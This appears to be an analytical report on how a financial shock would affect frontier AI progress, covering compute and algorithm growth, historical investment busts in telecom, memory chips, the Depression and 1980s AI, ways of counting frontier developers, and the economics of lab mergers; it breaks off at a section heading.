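OpenAI's data show how progress can move between stages of training. In November 2026, the company published how well its models predicted text after pretraining, the first stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, though they were released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from the later stages and from teaching models to reason. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

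### Better algorithms need experiments

A shortage of chips would do more harm than Kaplan's account might suggest, because researchers find better algorithms by trying them, and most ideas fail. In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final runs. Its GPT-5 model followed a year in which final runs got smaller and research compute nearly doubled. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a credit crunch forced labs to cut experiments, later models would be less efficient than they would otherwise be, even if every final run went ahead.

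Researchers also can't judge every idea by testing it on a small model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves only about 10% in a small training run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that could afford only small experiments might reject that method. And if its final runs stopped growing, it would benefit less from such methods. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small if labs measure their progress every few months, because the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

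A shortage of compute would also encourage labs to choose their experiments more carefully. If a lab has 100 proposed experiments and can run only half of them, it will drop the least promising ones, so it should lose less than half of the expected progress. In 2025, METR's researchers similarly expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more work on algorithms making up part of the loss.

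AI systems that do research could offset more of the slowdown. METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

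Compute spending alone doesn't explain this acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs rose about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Combined with the press figures for 2025, this suggests that spending grew about fourfold a year until 2025 and a little under fivefold a year after that. On a logarithmic scale, spending grew only about 12% faster while capabilities advanced twice as fast, which Whitfill and colleagues' rule would not have predicted.

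But Anthropic's AI researchers did this work while its compute was growing very quickly, so the lack of a bottleneck then doesn't rule one out in a credit crunch. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

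### How far behind would a two-year slowdown leave a lab?

Suppose a lab's training compute has been growing fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's compute spending, and the efficiency of its methods sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Its effective compute then grows 24-fold a year (4 × 6), or 576-fold in two years.

If a financial shock halves the logarithmic growth rate of the lab's compute for two years, its compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold. In one case, algorithmic progress continues at sixfold a year. In the other, it slows in proportion, to about 2.45-fold (the square root of six), because the lab has fewer chips for experiments. The last column shows how much earlier the lab would have reached the same effective compute on its old trend.

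| Case | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Effective compute after two years | Shortfall against trend | Time behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 4-fold | 6-fold | 576-fold | none | none |
| Only compute slows | 2-fold | 6-fold | 144-fold | 4-fold | about 5 months |
| Algorithms slow too | 2-fold | 2.45-fold | 24-fold | 24-fold | 1 year |

The last case gives a delay of exactly a year whatever the starting rates, because everything moves at half speed for two years. The five-month delay depends on how much of the lab's progress comes from algorithms. With the 3.5-fold estimate from Whitfill and colleagues, it would be about six months. If algorithms improved faster than sixfold, the delay would be shorter.

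Their estimate of the link between effective compute and time horizon converts these shortfalls into differences in capability. If the lab's best model would have had a time horizon of 100 hours without the shock, its time horizon would instead be about 53 hours if compute growth alone slowed, and about 24 hours if algorithmic progress slowed too. In both cases the lab would still have a far better model than at the start.

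If research keeps its share of the lab's compute, the delay would probably fall between these two cases. Algorithmic progress would slow because researchers would have fewer chips than planned, but it might slow less than proportionally because the lab could drop its weakest experiments and its researchers would keep having ideas. With the 45% reduction that Whitfill and colleagues found when they added human researchers, the delay would be about 11 months.

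If the lab protected its customers instead, the delay could be longer than a year. In the earlier example, research compute fell by a third while total compute doubled, so experiments slowed much more than the growth in total compute did. The effect would take time to appear, since researchers could still draw on results from earlier experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes months, so a two-year shortage would be long enough for much of the effect to appear.

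If the lab's compute and algorithms went back to growing at their old rates after the shock, it would remain five months or a year behind the old trend. Closing the gap would take a period of unusually fast growth, perhaps from buying chips that other companies could not pay for.

Halving the growth of compute is a severe shock. The world's stock of AI compute would grow about that slowly in the first year if companies stopped increasing the amount they add each year. In the milder case described earlier, where firms lost half of the money they borrow, the stock still grew 2.25-fold in a year instead of 2.5-fold. Slowing a lab's compute growth by the same proportion for one year would put it about six weeks behind if its algorithmic progress also slowed, and less than three weeks behind if it didn't.

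A rich lab might lose even less. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for chips. A lab short of cash could not do this, and might lose compute to richer rivals even while the world's total grew.

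## Did technical progress slow after earlier investment busts?

The delays calculated above come from a model, and earlier investment busts offer a rough check on it. In the telecommunications bust, the memory chip bust and the Great Depression, investment fell by half or more and many firms failed or merged. Technical progress continued in all three, though not always at the same rate as before. AI also had a bust in the late 1980s, but it began differently.

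### Telecommunications after 2000

In the late 1990s, phone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that capital spending on long-distance networks grew 29% a year from 1996 to 2001.

Telecom companies built far too much fibre capacity. Odlyzko calculated in *What caused the telecom crash* that the total length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, but demand grew about fourfold. Investors had believed a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year.

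Noam wrote that when the money ran out, the industry's capital investment fell by half and its research and development "withered". Light Reading's *Chapter 11* (2003) counted seven telecom bankruptcies in 2000, 26 in 2001 and 33 in 2002. Most of these companies stayed in business. The largest, WorldCom, had $104 billion of assets before it filed and emerged as MCI in 2004, according to Time. Verizon bought MCI in 2006, well after the crash.

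Buyers paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost to build. Tyco sold its undersea network for $130 million (Tyco International, *Tyco To Sell Its Tyco Global Network To India's VSNL*, 2004), and an analyst told Light Reading that it had cost about $3 billion to build. Two Asian companies agreed to invest $250 million in the bankrupt carrier Global Crossing for 61.5% of its shares, according to Euromoney's *How the big ones got away*, which valued the whole company at about $400 million. Its network had cost around $10 billion, according to the Australian site Caslon.

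A low purchase price lets the new owner charge less, as with a failed neocloud's chips. Tyco would have needed $300 million of profit a year to earn 10% on $3 billion. The buyer needed only $13 million a year to earn 10% on what it paid, although it still had to maintain the cables. Prices were already falling fast because of the glut. One data connection that cost $590,000 a year in 2001 cost $194,000 in 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom Bankruptcy Wave May Become Self-Perpetuating*.

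Internet traffic kept growing through the bust. The best measurements Odlyzko found come from ESnet, a network that serves US government laboratories. Its traffic grew only 20% in the year to June 2001, then an average of 87% a year over the next three years. From 2000 to 2007 it grew 85% a year, almost exactly the rate of the 1990s. But ESnet's users did not depend on investors, so the bust may have affected it less than most networks.

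Growth in commercial traffic slowed somewhat more. *Internet traffic* reproduces estimates for the main US internet links, which show traffic doubling every year from 2000 to 2002 and then rising by roughly 54% a year until 2006. The early estimates double so exactly that they are probably based partly on an assumed growth rate.

Traffic measures how much people use a network, not how fast its technology improves. Carriers could serve more traffic for years without new inventions, because some were using less than a tenth of their fibre. Optical equipment seems to have improved more slowly after the crash. By the late 1990s, a long-distance link could send 10 gigabits a second on each colour of light. Links that could send 100 gigabits a second on each colour came into commercial use only around 2010.

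The OECD's *After the Telecommunications Bubble* found that the crash hurt equipment makers badly. This left them less money for research. They also had less reason to do it, since few carriers needed faster links while so much fibre lay unused. Nortel, a Canadian company that helped develop the faster links, went bankrupt in 2009. Its rival Ciena bought Nortel's optical business for about $770 million and kept developing the technology.

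### Why fibre outlasts AI chips

Much of the cost of a fibre route goes into digging trenches or laying cable on the seabed. The fibre can last for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Fibre that nobody needed in 2001 could therefore carry far more data in 2010 than its builders had planned.

Nobody can upgrade an AI chip this way. Suppose new chips do 40% more work per dollar each year. After five years, a dollar buys more than five times as much computing, so a chip that cost $30,000 should sell for less than $6,000 even if it has never been used. The old chip also uses more electricity for the same work. Although old chips don't get faster, a shortage can keep them profitable for longer, as CoreWeave has found.

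The longest-lasting parts of an AI data center are its building, cooling and grid connection. A company that bought a bankrupt neocloud might therefore gain more in the long run from its sites than from its chips.

### Memory chips after 2008

DRAM is the memory a computer uses while running programs. Its makers need factories that cost billions of dollars, and one company's DRAM is much like another's, so overbuilding quickly leads to a price war. DRAM makers had already built too many factories when the 2008 financial crisis cut demand. Worldwide sales of chip-making equipment fell 63%, from about $42.8 billion in 2007 to $15.9 billion in 2009. Those sales cover equipment for all chips, but memory makers were among the companies that cut spending most.

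Qimonda, a German company that made roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM, filed for insolvency in January 2009. The state of Saxony, Qimonda's parent company Infineon and a Portuguese bank had put together a rescue package of €325 million, but Qimonda needed more. Japan rescued its own DRAM maker, Elpida, with ¥30 billion of public money that year, but Elpida went bankrupt in February 2012, owing about ¥448 billion. The American company Micron took it over in 2013 in a deal worth ¥200 billion, less than half of that debt.

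About ten companies made DRAM in large quantities before the crisis. After Micron bought Elpida, three of them (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) had more than 90% of the market.

Progress was much slower after this consolidation than before it:

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in DRAM capacity or density | About 60% a year in the mid-1990s, 25–40% by 2011 | About 7% a year in the decade to 2024 |
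| Fall in price per bit | About 37% a year on average, 1957–2020 | About 15% a year from 2010 |

The earlier capacity figures come from Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* and measure the memory on one chip. The later figure is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the memory in a given area of silicon doubled in ten years. This difference in measurement is far too small to explain the gap between the earlier and later figures. The price figures come from the research group AI Impacts.

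This slowdown had begun long before Qimonda failed, so the mergers did not start it. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which has to hold enough charge for the chip to read. As engineers made the capacitors narrower, they had to make them taller to hold the same charge. Such tall, thin structures are very hard to manufacture, which would have slowed progress however many companies were making DRAM.

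Prices are weaker evidence of technical progress than density because they also depend on competition and shortages. DRAM prices more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, though the technology was still improving. With fewer rivals, the surviving makers may have had less reason to build factories and cut prices. Hard disks and processors also ended up with only a few makers, so it is similarly hard to separate the effects of physical limits from those of reduced competition.

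Measures of density and price also leave out some of what the survivors achieved. In 2013 SK Hynix introduced high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips so that a processor can read them much faster. Today's AI chips depend on it. The Chinese company ChangXin Memory, founded in 2016, based its first designs partly on Qimonda's technology, which helped it enter the market years after Qimonda failed.

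### Patents in the Great Depression

Between 1929 and 1932, private investment in the United States fell by almost 90% in dollar terms, and thousands of banks failed. Yet the economist Alexander Field found that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century. Two studies of patents help explain how technology could advance despite the collapse.

Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, studied 2,064 companies that had research laboratories and together obtained more than 140,000 patents between 1920 and 1938. They divided the number of banks suspended in each company's home county in 1930–1933 by the number that existed there in 1929.

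Like the study of the 2007 credit crisis, this one had to separate the effects of lost credit from those of lost customers, so the economists focused on publicly traded companies. These companies mostly sold nationwide, so those in the same industry faced similar demand, but they still borrowed partly from local banks. If two such companies differed mainly in how many of their local banks had failed, a difference in their patents was probably due to credit.

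When bank distress was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between counties), these companies filed 7% fewer patents. In industries that relied heavily on outside finance, the drop was 19%, and later inventors cited the patents less often. Nanda and Nicholas found no clear effect in other industries. They also found that the affected companies in finance-dependent industries moved away from their most original research.

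Only 13% of the companies in the sample were in the worst position, in both a finance-dependent industry and a county with above-average bank distress. Even the worst-hit companies had begun to catch up by the end of the 1930s. Others kept investing throughout the decade. In 1937, the chemicals company DuPont made 40% of its sales from products that did not exist before 1929.

*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) includes independent inventors, who worked outside companies and had produced most American patents before the Depression. They rarely borrowed from banks but often raised money from wealthy local people, much as startups now do from angel investors. Local banks helped inventors and investors find each other.

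The economists compared how patenting changed after 1929 in counties where at least one bank was suspended in 1930–1933 and in counties where none was, allowing for differences between states. The table shows the change in counties with suspensions relative to the others.

| Who filed the patents | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Independent inventors | -13% |
| Companies with no earlier patents | -3.4% |
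| Small established companies | No measurable change |
| Large established companies | +6.4% |

Before 1930, independent patenting had followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Falling land prices, which also made local investors poorer, predicted a similar drop in independent patents, but unemployment and falling retail sales did not. This suggests that a shortage of money hurt inventors more than a shortage of customers did. The gap in independent patenting lasted 70 years.

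Young and inexperienced inventors had the largest declines in independent patenting and the largest gains in patenting at big companies. Many of them probably took jobs because they could no longer fund their own work. The decline was mostly in patents that later inventors seldom cited. Total citations to independent patents showed essentially no relative decline, which suggests that independent inventors could still fund most of their best ideas.

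The two studies seem to disagree about big companies. Nanda and Nicholas found that bank distress reduced their patenting, while Babina and colleagues found that it rose. Timing may be one reason, since Nanda and Nicholas found the greatest harm in the early 1930s, while Babina and colleagues averaged over whole decades, long enough for companies to recover and hire. Another may be that Nanda and Nicholas covered only companies with research laboratories.

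Comparisons of this kind can't measure the national effect, but total patents fell by about a fifth from the 1920s to the 1930s. Patents filed by independent inventors fell from 227,000 to 133,000, while companies' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000. Large firms therefore offset only a small part of the decline in independent inventors' patents, though they may have offset more of the lost value.

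### The AI bust of the late 1980s

In the 1980s, companies and governments put money into expert systems, programs that followed rules engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one, XCON, to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts, saving millions of dollars a year. But engineers had to rewrite the rules whenever the products changed, and expert systems often failed on cases nobody had foreseen.

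Many AI developers used Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. In 1987 the market for them, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same software. The US military's research agency, DARPA, also cut its AI funding sharply after a new head of its computing office decided that expert systems had little future. No reliable figure exists for the total fall in investment, but the writer Harvey Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993.

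Doubts about the technology did more to cause this bust than any shortage of credit. Slow progress in expert systems came before the funding cuts, so the cuts can't be its main cause. Todd warned against reversing cause and effect in this way.

Other kinds of AI kept improving. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to read handwritten postal codes. The chess computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Buyers of PCs and workstations had paid for the development of cheaper, faster computers, which also helped researchers with little funding. Researchers could not count on the same help now, because AI companies are among the main buyers of the most advanced chips, and an AI slump would reduce the money available for designing better ones.

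### What carries over to AI

The telecommunications bust is the most common comparison, but it may understate the harm from an AI bust. Internet traffic could keep growing after 2001 because the industry had already built enough fibre for years of growth. In late 2026, customers wanted more AI compute than suppliers could provide, so a credit crunch would start without a large stock of unused compute.

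AI chips lose value quickly, so the length of a bust matters more than it did for fibre. Alphabet expects a new server to last six years, and half of that time would pass during a three-year halt in construction. A buyer with cash could gain a great deal of compute by buying cheap chips in the first year, but by the third year the same chips would be much less useful for training frontier models.

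If demand for AI survives, an owner of cheap data centers can keep them in use and spend the income on research. DRAM makers could invest again after 2009 because people kept buying phones and computers. If demand disappears too, the surviving companies may own plenty of chips and still cut research, as optical equipment makers did when carriers had no use for faster links.

A shock that began in finance would probably resemble the Depression more than the AI bust of the 1980s. Large companies with cash could hire people from weaker ones and continue much of their work. But frontier AI depends on finance, like the industries that Nanda and Nicholas found were hit hardest, and a new lab today needs far more money than an independent inventor did in the 1930s. If the shock instead came because models had stopped improving, rescuing the labs would keep their researchers employed but wouldn't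 solve the technical problem. Progress might then depend on people trying different methods, as it did after expert systems failed.

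## How many developers are at the frontier of AI?

Frontier AI developers are harder to count than large memory-chip makers, whose number fell from about ten to three, because "frontier" has no agreed boundary. In late November 2026, three companies had models within five points of the best score on a widely used index, and at least ten developers were less than a year behind. A financial shock could reduce one of these numbers without changing the other.

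### Counting by training compute

Some laws set the boundary by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply these rules to models below the threshold.

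California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish safety information about their new frontier models. The strictest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Outsiders often have to estimate how many operations it took to train a model. For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

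Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but several came from the same companies. At least seven active developers have probably crossed that threshold: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Inflection also crossed it in 2023, before Microsoft hired most of its staff. Because the number of developers that have ever crossed the threshold can't fall, it can't be used to detect consolidation.

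Fewer developers have passed 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was probably above it too. The chip numbers and training times given earlier imply 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 operations if OpenAI used H100s at 40% of their maximum speed. Anthropic seems to have at least one model above 10^26, since Kaplan wrote only that most of its 2026 models were below it. So three developers have probably passed 10^26, and Google may be a fourth.

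Counting frontier developers by training compute now misses some of them, because some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have advanced the frontier. The problem was already visible in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 rivalled leading models after about 3 × 10^24 training operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

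A moving boundary works better. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. But one company could hold several of those five places.

### Counting by test scores

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. Anthropic had the best score in November 2026, at 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI had about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and Google had 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

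The next-highest scores were much lower. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI scored 46 in late October and Meta scored 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The table compares November with mid-July, using scores from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Distance from the best score | Mid-July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
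|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Less than 10 points | 6: also SpaceXAI, Meta and Z.ai (a Chinese developer) | 3: the same |

Part of the drop from six to three came from a change in the tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index on 27 October, the gap between the best model and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. The new version relies more on private questions, which developers can't have included in their training data, and gives science more weight. Kimi scored highest of any model on one test of computer tasks, but only 34% on a related test of scientific work, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) had warned two months earlier that a single set of tests gives a misleading history of the gap, because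 every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

Other rankings put the developers in a different order. On Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google's best model ranked first, Meta's fourth and Anthropic's seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd but was only 39 rating points behind Google's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Google's answer to Kimi K3's about 56% of the time. A count of developers in the top 20 would exclude Moonshot because of that small difference.

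The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a common scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra apparently held its top two places in mid-November (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). The same two developers held the top two places on both indexes.

### Counting by months behind

A time lag is easier to interpret than a number of points. A developer's lag is the number of days since the release of the first leading model that scored at least as well as the developer's best model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The 177 days run from 9 June, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

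By the same method, Meta and SpaceXAI were no more than about six months behind. In early September, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's best model at 48 points and Fable 5 at 50. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 was one point behind Fable 5 in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Both companies have since released models, which may have reduced their lag.

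Three more Chinese developers were probably less than a year behind. On the September version of the index, Alibaba's best open-weight model scored 40, DeepSeek's scored 36 and Z.ai's scored at least 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the leading models when Google released it in February, scored 30 (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)).

| Time behind the leader, early December 2026 | Developers |
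|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Less than 6 months | 7: also Moonshot, Meta, SpaceXAI, Amazon |
| Less than 12 months | At least 10: also Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek |

These counts are sensitive to small changes. Moonshot missed the three-month group by two days, and Amazon made the six-month group by less than a week. The lags for Meta and SpaceXAI come from older tests and might be longer on the October version.

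Mistral's position is less clear. It was not among the six developers above 50 points in July, or among the seven that Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked in September. In October, no downloadable model scored above 32 points, so Mistral's were at least 33 points below the score Anthropic reached in November. Even so, Mistral may be less than a year behind.

### Counting by control of compute

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, a little under a quarter of the world total, because it makes its own chips and also buys Nvidia's. Microsoft had roughly 18%, Amazon 13%, Meta 12% and Oracle 5%.

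These shares don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits cloud suppliers with the compute they rent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind can't use all of Google's chips because Google also needs them for cloud customers, search and advertising.

Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of five American developers uses, measured in units of one Nvidia H100 chip's computing power.

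| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

The concentration index used in merger reviews is about 2,220 for these five developers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 4.5, the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration.

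A merger between any two of the five companies would leave four, but its effect on the concentration of compute would depend on which two merged. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic merged and kept all their compute, the index would rise to about 3,220, equivalent to 3.1 developers with equal compute. If Meta and SpaceXAI merged instead, it would rise only to about 2,550, equivalent to 3.9.

If Microsoft bought OpenAI, the index would not change, because Microsoft's own lab is not one of the five, but the number of large independent labs would fall from two to one.

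The estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it might have had far more compute than OpenAI or about as much as Meta. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers, and including them would lower the index.

### Was the field already narrowing?

Ownership of compute was becoming more concentrated well before credit tightened in September 2026, and three startups had already left the frontier through deals in 2024. Catching up had also become much harder for a new lab, as OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

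Competition on capability, by contrast, grew in the summer before the squeeze, when the number of developers near the top tripled. According to Artificial Analysis, one or two labs had held the lead at any given time for most of the period after late 2022. As of early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model that scored 51 or more on the version of the firm's index then in use. By mid-July, six developers had.

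The number of frontier developers fell back to three in the autumn, during the credit squeeze, but the timing is poor evidence that tight credit caused the fall. The tests changed, and the labs were still using chips that they or their suppliers had paid for much earlier. Meta, which has a large profitable business, dropped out of the leading group, while OpenAI stayed in it despite its trouble raising money.

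### Chinese developers in a Western shock

A Western credit crunch would affect Chinese developers less directly. Alibaba can fund AI from its shopping and cloud businesses, and startups such as Moonshot raise much of their money in China. Chinese companies mostly use Huawei's chips or versions of Nvidia's and AMD's chips designed to comply with US export controls. Those controls limit their compute even when they have plenty of money. They also rent some chips abroad, and that supply could shrink if foreign cloud companies stopped building data centers.

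The gap could therefore close. Suppose a Chinese lab is three months behind, and a shock halves the speed of the Western leaders but doesn't slow the Chinese lab. The lab gains half a month on them every month and catches up after six months. It would probably take longer, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' models and published methods. But the number of developers at the frontier could rise during a bust because the leaders had slowed.

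### Early signs of consolidation

Changes in compute contracts would probably be the earliest sign that a lab is falling behind. A lab that gives up reserved chips, or rents its own to a competitor, will have less compute for its next model, even if its current one still ranks highly. SpaceX already rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Other signs would include building products on another developer's models, as Character.AI did, or losing researchers without replacing them.

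Each developer's share of compute should change before its test scores do. If the equivalent number of equal-sized developers fell from 4.5 to below 4, compute would have become much more concentrated, even if all five labs were still releasing models. Test scores can help confirm a trend if the comparison uses the same version of the tests throughout.

One missed release is weak evidence that a developer has left the frontier. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but had not done so by early September, when its best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index (Fortune (2026)). By the end of that month, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon and was back among the top three labs. Its next model took first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

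## Would fewer frontier developers speed up or slow progress?

If a shock leaves fewer frontier developers, the survivors may have more chips and researchers but less reason to hurry. Studies of other technology industries suggest that losing a competitor makes little difference to innovation while at least three remain. Their findings differ on whether a monopoly would innovate faster or slower.

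### What two labs gain by pooling compute

Suppose two equal labs merge while frontier training compute is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that additions of AI computing capacity have grown at that rate since 2024. The merged lab can train a model with twice as much compute as either could use alone. Each lab would have reached that scale by itself in about nine months, so the merger brings the larger model forward by about that long. This gain happens only once, because the merged lab then has to keep growing like any other.

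With fewer rivals, it might grow more slowly. The table shows how long a slower rate would take to cancel the gain.

| Compute growth per year after the merger | Time until the gain is gone |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as before | never |
| 2.25-fold | 6.6 years |
| 2-fold | 3.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4 years |

After that, the merged lab would fall further behind the old trend every year.

Nine months is probably an overestimate. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles every five months. A lab could also double its largest training run without merging. OpenAI spent only about 7% of its 2024 compute budget on final runs, so it could have taken the extra chips from other work. A merger would therefore help mainly by providing more compute for experiments.

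*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better methods, rather than larger training runs, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. On that estimate, nine months of growth in training compute would at first add only two to four months of overall progress. The gain could later approach nine months if the merged lab used its extra compute to find better methods and had enough good ideas to test.

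### Duplicated work and different approaches

Rival labs probably run many of the same experiments, because they keep their results secret from one another. Ending this duplication could speed up research.

Suppose two labs each spend $1 billion on the same idea, and each has a 50% chance of making it work. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. A merged lab could give the whole $2 billion to one team, which would help only if it raised that team's chance above 75%. If the two labs would have run exactly the same experiments, the second billion adds nothing, and a merged lab could spend it on another idea.

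Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, used this kind of reasoning to challenge an earlier model by Federico, Langus and Valletti, in which mergers reduced innovation. That model assumed that a merged company would split its research budget evenly between its two old teams. Denicolò and Polo showed that concentrating the money can produce more innovation, especially when innovations are valuable and extra spending keeps producing results. In an earlier version of the paper, they also say that mergers help more when the companies' projects are alike.

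A merged lab may also stop work that only looks like duplication. Two teams with the same goal can try different methods, and one new method can speed up the whole field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed the recent acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a single developer had controlled all the frontier compute and decided against that approach, few others could have tested it at scale.

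### Competition between equals

Competition can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how far apart the competitors are in technology. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explains this with a model in which every industry has two firms.

Suppose a firm that is one step ahead earns $10 billion a year, and the firm behind it earns nothing. If competition is weak, two firms that are level might earn $4 billion each. A level firm then gains $6 billion by moving ahead, and a firm that is behind gains $4 billion by catching up. If competition is fierce, level firms might earn only $1 billion each, so moving ahead gains a firm $9 billion and catching up gains it only $1 billion.

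Fiercer competition encourages innovation by firms with equally advanced technology and discourages it by firms that are behind. When competition is weak, firms' technology is usually about equal, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm is usually ahead and the other has little reason to try to catch up, so more competition slows innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

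Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 companies listed in London, across 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it. To check that competition was affecting innovation and not the reverse, they used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations and European trade reforms.

"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" measured competition by profit margins and found that innovation peaked where profits, after subtracting the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was about minus 3%. Taken literally, that puts Anthropic on the side of the peak where less competition would mean more innovation. But Anthropic lost money partly because it rented so much compute at short notice, so its margin is a poor measure of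 the competition it faces.

Fast copying is a better reason to think that competition helps AI progress. In the model, easier copying keeps firms level more of the time, so competition can increase further before innovation starts to fall. AI developers copy quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had their own within six months. However, the economic model can't show whether three developers are better than two, because it always has two firms and changes only how hard they compete.

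### Intel without AMD

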